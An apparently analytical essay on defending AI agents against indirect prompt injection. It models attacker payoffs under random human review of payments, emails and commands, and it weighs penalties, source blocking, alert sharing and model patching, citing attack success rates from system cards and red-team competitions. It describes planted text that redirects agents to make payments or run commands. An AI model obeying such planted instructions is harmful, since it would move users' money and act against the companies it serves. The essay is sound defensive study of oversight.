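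Progress against injection attacks was fast in 2026, at least at Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that attacks through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In July, the figure for Opus 5 was about 7% (one scenario in 14), though the attacking software may have changed in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

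Safeguards outside the model have also improved. In July's browser tests, professional attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, they succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with Anthropic's automatic checks switched on. Against Opus 5, they succeeded in 11 without safeguards and in none with the checks on.

A test in which no attacks succeeded doesn't show that none ever will, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also started with attack success rates near zero. None of these studies included a person reviewing calls at random, and in all of them the attacker lost only time when an attempt failed, so they measure the case where P = 0.

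### Making failure expensive again

The company can partly restore the original game by penalizing each failed attempt. Suppose the attacker can retry indefinitely but loses P with each failure. On a tool with coverage c, the attacker fails c/(1 − c) times on average before succeeding, so the expected payoff from persisting is R − Pc/(1 − c). The table compares the best random rules.

| Loss per failure (P) | Attacker's payoff, one attempt | Attacker's payoff, unlimited attempts |
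|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 5.17 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.28 |

When an attacker loses as much from a failed attempt as they would gain from a stolen payment, unlimited retries barely help them. A company can't imprison anonymous attackers, but it may be able to prevent them from trying again.

The most direct way to limit repeated attempts is to block their source. Once a reviewer recognises an attack, the company can find the planted text and stop the agent from reading anything else from that sender, account or website. Let s be the chance that the attacker can try again after a failure, for example by opening a new account. If a successful attack is worth R to the attacker, persisting on a tool with coverage c is worth R(1 − c)/(1 − sc), so the best coverage for each tool depends on s.

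| Chance of another try (s) | Payments reviewed | Emails reviewed | Commands reviewed | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 35% | 3% | 3.87 |
| 20% | 64% | 36% | 0% | 4.13 |
| 50% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 4.85 |
| 90% | 87% | 13% | 0% | 5.91 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 |

A block that works half the time prevents about half of the company's added losses from retries without penalty, while one that works a tenth of the time prevents almost none. Blocking can therefore be valuable in a banking app, where a new identity is hard to get, and nearly useless for email, where a new address is easy to get. It can also backfire, because an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox may not mind if the company stops reading the supplier's invoices, and a rival might get the supplier blocked on purpose.

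Staff can tighten review after a detection without knowing who the attacker is. Suppose that after the first caught attack, they check every payment, email and command until someone has removed the planted text. A second attempt can then gain at most 1, through the calendar, and the best everyday rule limits the attacker to 4.21. But staff would have to do three times as many reviews during that period, which would make them less attentive. If they return to normal before finding the text, a patient attacker can wait and try again. Suspending the assistant avoids both problems and limits the attacker to 3.87, but it lets anyone who can plant an obvious injection shut the assistant down.

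Sharing indicators, such as the text of a detected attack, works best against untargeted injections. Suppose ten companies' assistants read the same planted page one after another, and each company reviews 61% of payments. Without sharing, the attacker can expect 3.87 successful payments. If the first company to catch the attack immediately warns the rest, and they can all recognise the text, the expected number falls to 0.63. Random checks are more valuable with sharing than in the original game, because one review that catches the attack protects every company that hasn't yet read the page.

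Attackers can reword an attack to avoid recognition, but many don't seem to bother. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the UK and US government AI security institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on an open model but failed on every closed one, because a public list of working attacks would also help attackers. Attacks on the most robust model, Opus 4.5, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, so a warning from one company may well matter to users of a different model.

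A patch that works makes an attacker's earlier search worthless. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the natural way to patch a model, which is to train a new version on attacks that worked against the old one. It warns that a model trained on a limited set of handmade attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario, and Google generated attacks automatically to get a wider range. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A new version doesn't always help, though. Within 15 attempts, for example, attackers broke GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time.

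Patches to the surrounding safeguards can arrive sooner than a new model. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Someone has to notice the attack before either kind of patch can be made, and the random review may be what catches an attacker who tries only a few times.
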